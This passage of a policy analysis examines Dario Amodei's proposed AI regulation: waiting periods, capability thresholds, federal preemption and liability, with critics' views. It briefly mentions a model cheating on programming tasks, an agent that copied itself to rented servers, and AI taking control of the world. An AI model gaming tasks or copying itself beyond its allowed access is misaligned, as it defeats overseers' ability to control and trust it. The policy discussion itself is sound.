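There would also be disputes about what improves a model's capabilities. A technique that stops a model from cheating on programming tasks makes it safer, and probably a better programmer too. If the law allowed safety research during the wait, a company could call much of its ordinary research safety research. Embedded evaluators would be well placed to notice this, since they could see what the new model was working on.

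### Pacing by capability

Pacing, the fifth principle, would make progress in capabilities depend on progress in safety. In September Amodei suggested two ways to do this. The government could limit the computing power that companies spend on capabilities research. Or it could set capability thresholds and stop a company from training or deploying a model above one unless the company's safety and security had improved to match. According to Parekh, Amodei now prefers thresholds run by a qualified agency because they reward companies for making models safer, while a computing limit only slows them down.

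For example, the agency might set a threshold at the ability to carry out a major cyberattack without human help. A company whose next model was likely to cross it would have to show that thieves could not steal the weights and that its monitoring would catch an attack. A company that could show this in March could go ahead then, while a rival that needed until September would have to wait. Under a computing limit, both would slow down about equally, however careful they were.

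Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, would rather cap the computing power used for AI research. He also doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments about risk, given the current state of the science. That is a strong reason to prefer a cap, at least for now, because a regulator can measure computing power far more easily than the adequacy of safeguards. The agency could combine the two methods by capping every company's research computing and raising the cap for those that met its safety standard.

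Parekh thinks the fifth principle and the government's power to block models together come close to a license to train. The government could stop a company from training a model even if no danger was imminent. Under the October draft, Commerce would have to prove an imminent danger before it could stop anything.

### Who would stop a model?

Lifland quotes Amodei as writing that the government should be able to block releases, training and internal use that present "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wants such decisions to follow a "well-defined administrative process" so that they are not arbitrary or secretive.

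This standard is much broader than the draft's, which requires an imminent danger of one of three kinds. It would almost certainly cover the earlier example of a model that helps people make nerve gas, and might well cover the agent that copied itself to rented servers but had harmed nobody.

A law could satisfy the essay's wording whether an agency or a court makes the decision. "Administrative process" usually refers to a procedure inside a government agency, which gives notice, hears the company and issues a written decision that the company can challenge in court. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders work roughly like this. But in a post on X in October, during the dispute over the draft, Amodei had defended a procedure that runs through the courts, as the draft's does.

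An agency could act faster than a judge but would be more likely to take away a company's main product by mistake. Amodei's wording rules out an unexplained action like the government's against Fable 5. It leaves open how quickly an order could take effect, what Commerce would have to prove and how much a court should defer to the department.

### A federal floor

Amodei's position on state law is clearer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that any federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He cites the urgency of the situation.

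The draft would instead override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the subjects that matter most for frontier models. Amodei conceded in October that this clause was too broad. With a federal floor, Massachusetts could require evaluations every four months even if Congress required them only twice a year. California could go on suing companies that broke its disclosure law, and New York could try again to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models.

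The words "primarily" and "most areas" leave room for exceptions. An exception for a common incident report would do little harm, but one for outside evaluation would bring back much of what the critics disliked in October. Until Anthropic lists the exceptions it wants, nobody can tell how much its position has changed.

Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about the floor. He would accept at most a very narrow preemption clause, limited to what the federal law already specifically covered. He sees more room for national rules on ordinary matters such as deepfakes, content labels and child safety. The draft does nearly the opposite, leaving child safety to the states and putting the rules on catastrophic risk under federal control.

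States might find some of the five principles hard to strengthen. A state can set conditions for selling a model to its residents, but its power over research in another state is much less certain. If New York adopted a 120-day waiting period, a company could argue that the rule did not apply to its laboratory in San Francisco. California would be in a better position because Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters there. Most of the country might therefore never have a waiting period stricter than the federal minimum.

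### Liability

Amodei also writes that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. He says a company should be responsible for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care, and courts should divide responsibility according to fault. This position changes little, because the draft would preserve state common law on liability and the June framework also rejected a liability shield for companies that comply.

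Suppose a company follows every federal rule, but its engineers ignore repeated warnings that criminals are using its model to attack hospitals. An attack does $200 million of damage. A jury assigns 60 percent of the fault to the criminals, 30 percent to the company and 10 percent to the hospitals, which had not updated their software. The company must pay its share, $60 million, even though it complied with federal law.

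The criminals owe $120 million that nobody will ever collect. In some states the hospitals could recover part or all of this from the company, while in others they would bear the loss. Amodei's principle follows existing liability law, so it would not change these differences. Victims would also still have to prove that the company was careless, which is hard when the company holds the evidence.

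David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, would rely much more on liability. In September he argued that AI companies should be disciplined by product liability rather than a system of government approvals, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Amodei answers in the essay that liability alone cannot ensure safety and the country needs both. Mowshowitz agrees, because a company's incentives under liability law don't match the public's. The mismatch is worst for the largest disasters. A company worth $1 trillion cannot pay for $5 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the last $4 trillion.

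### What Anthropic is already doing

Anthropic has started applying a weak version of the waiting period to itself. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports that the model can still do safety and alignment research during those days if the company considers it safe for internal use. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

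The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. Smaller research projects continue in the meantime.

Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to work such as alignment and security, after moving dozens earlier. It has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models. Parekh writes that the pause will last until Anthropic improves its classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to misuse a model.

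These steps are much weaker than the proposed law. Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants Congress to impose. In the earlier example, it delays model B by one week, while the law would delay it by a month or more. No agency can lengthen the wait or punish Anthropic for ending it early. The Straits Times saw the gap between Anthropic's steps and the proposed law as a sign of pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors.

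### Häggström on the 14 days

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, sharply criticized the two-week wait. In September he had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. After Amodei's second essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that 85 km/h would have been a better figure than 50.

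To support this, he supposes that there are six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control of the world. If each brings a 14-day wait, the total delay is 6 × 14 = 84 days. This is a high estimate because he assumes that research stops completely during each wait. If the older models keep working at half the speed, as in the example above, the delay is 42 days.

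Häggström's deeper objection is that Amodei favors a longer wait but won't adopt one unless his competitors do too. Häggström thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do, and should preferably stop altogether.

In the essay, Amodei had already rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also argues that a leading company can pull its rivals toward safer practices, partly because people choose employers with good reputations. Parekh reports him as saying that even six weeks is a lot in a race where the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

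The example can be used to estimate roughly how a longer wait would affect Anthropic's lead. Suppose Anthropic is 90 days ahead of its nearest rival, and each new model doubles the speed of research. A 60-day wait would shorten the lead by 30 days per generation and end it in three generations, while a 14-day wait would shorten it by seven days per generation, so it would last about 13. Amodei's worry about acting alone is reasonable for the full 60 days, but it doesn't explain why he chose 14, because with a 30-day wait the lead would still last six generations, which is as many as Häggström thinks there may be.

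Mowshowitz is skeptical of Anthropic's larger strategy. He argues that the company is racing toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to lead on safety, and that this pushes other companies to race too. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. He also points out that a company can set a good example without being in the lead. Amodei admits that this works to some extent, though less powerfully.

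### Lifland on a longer slowdown

Lifland welcomed the first three principles and the idea of a waiting period. He also supports letting the government block models. He expects problems with this, but he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work. His main objection is that the whole package would gain too little time.

His group modeled the delays these waits would cause, and its estimates here are medians of very wide ranges. If every company had to observe the 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027, even for small improvements, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout this period, these milestones would arrive about two and four weeks later, respectively.

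The group estimates that delaying pretraining by six weeks sets Anthropic back only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so when pretraining starts in January, the company can use what its researchers have learned since November and make up most of the lost time.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so an American law alone could not slow AI for that long without letting China take the lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

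Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligent AI safely. In September Amodei wrote that spending even an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from a reliable solution, and if he is right, even a very good American law would not be enough.

But the waiting period also looks too short by Amodei's own standard, because two to five months is much less than the year or two he hoped for. For the delay to last that long, either the agency would have to lengthen the wait greatly or most of the extra time would have to come from the capability thresholds. That makes the fifth principle more important than the speed limit, even though the speed limit got the headlines.

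Amodei wants cooperation with China, which was the last step of his September plan. In the new essay he also praises the White House for agreeing with China on a hotline for reporting incidents. Some people fear that any slowdown would hand China the lead. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back. These include three bills Amodei supports, which would tighten controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

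### Too strict for smaller companies?

Lifland and Mowshowitz both supported important parts of the essay, so Terry (2026) is too sweeping in saying that it had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post on the website of the conservative magazine *National Review*. On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders published their own, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, though Parekh notes that they named no role for government or means of enforcement.

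Sacks made the most specific complaint that the rules would be too strict. On 30 November he attacked the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in Anthropic's proposals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The leading models take about 10²⁷ operations to train, a hundred times more. He argued that the lower figure would burden small developers with costs that rich laboratories can easily afford. In October he had predicted that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

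He leaves out the financial test in Anthropic's June framework, as Radar Digital points out. As computing gets cheaper, many startups may eventually train models using more than 10²⁵ operations, but few will earn $500 million a year from AI or spend $1 billion a year on research.

Sacks's argument is stronger for companies just above the line. Suppose a careful evaluation costs $5 million and a company needs two a year. That $10 million would be about 1.7 percent of revenue for a company that earns $600 million, but only 0.02 percent for one that earns $50 billion. If the smaller company's best model used a hundredth as much computing as the leading ones, the company might pay for a full safety evaluation of a model far from the frontier. Congress could avoid this by raising the computing threshold over time, while still covering any model that showed dangerous abilities in a short, cheap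 test.

The agency's discretion over the waiting period is a greater danger to the large companies. An administration that disliked one of them could extend its wait to a year while letting its competitors carry on, which would do more lasting damage than a short ban on selling a model. Amodei's "well-defined administrative process" would help if it included the rule from Anthropic's June framework that the agency must hold all models of equivalent ability to the same standards. The agency could then lengthen the wait for everyone when the danger grew, but not just for a company the administration disliked.
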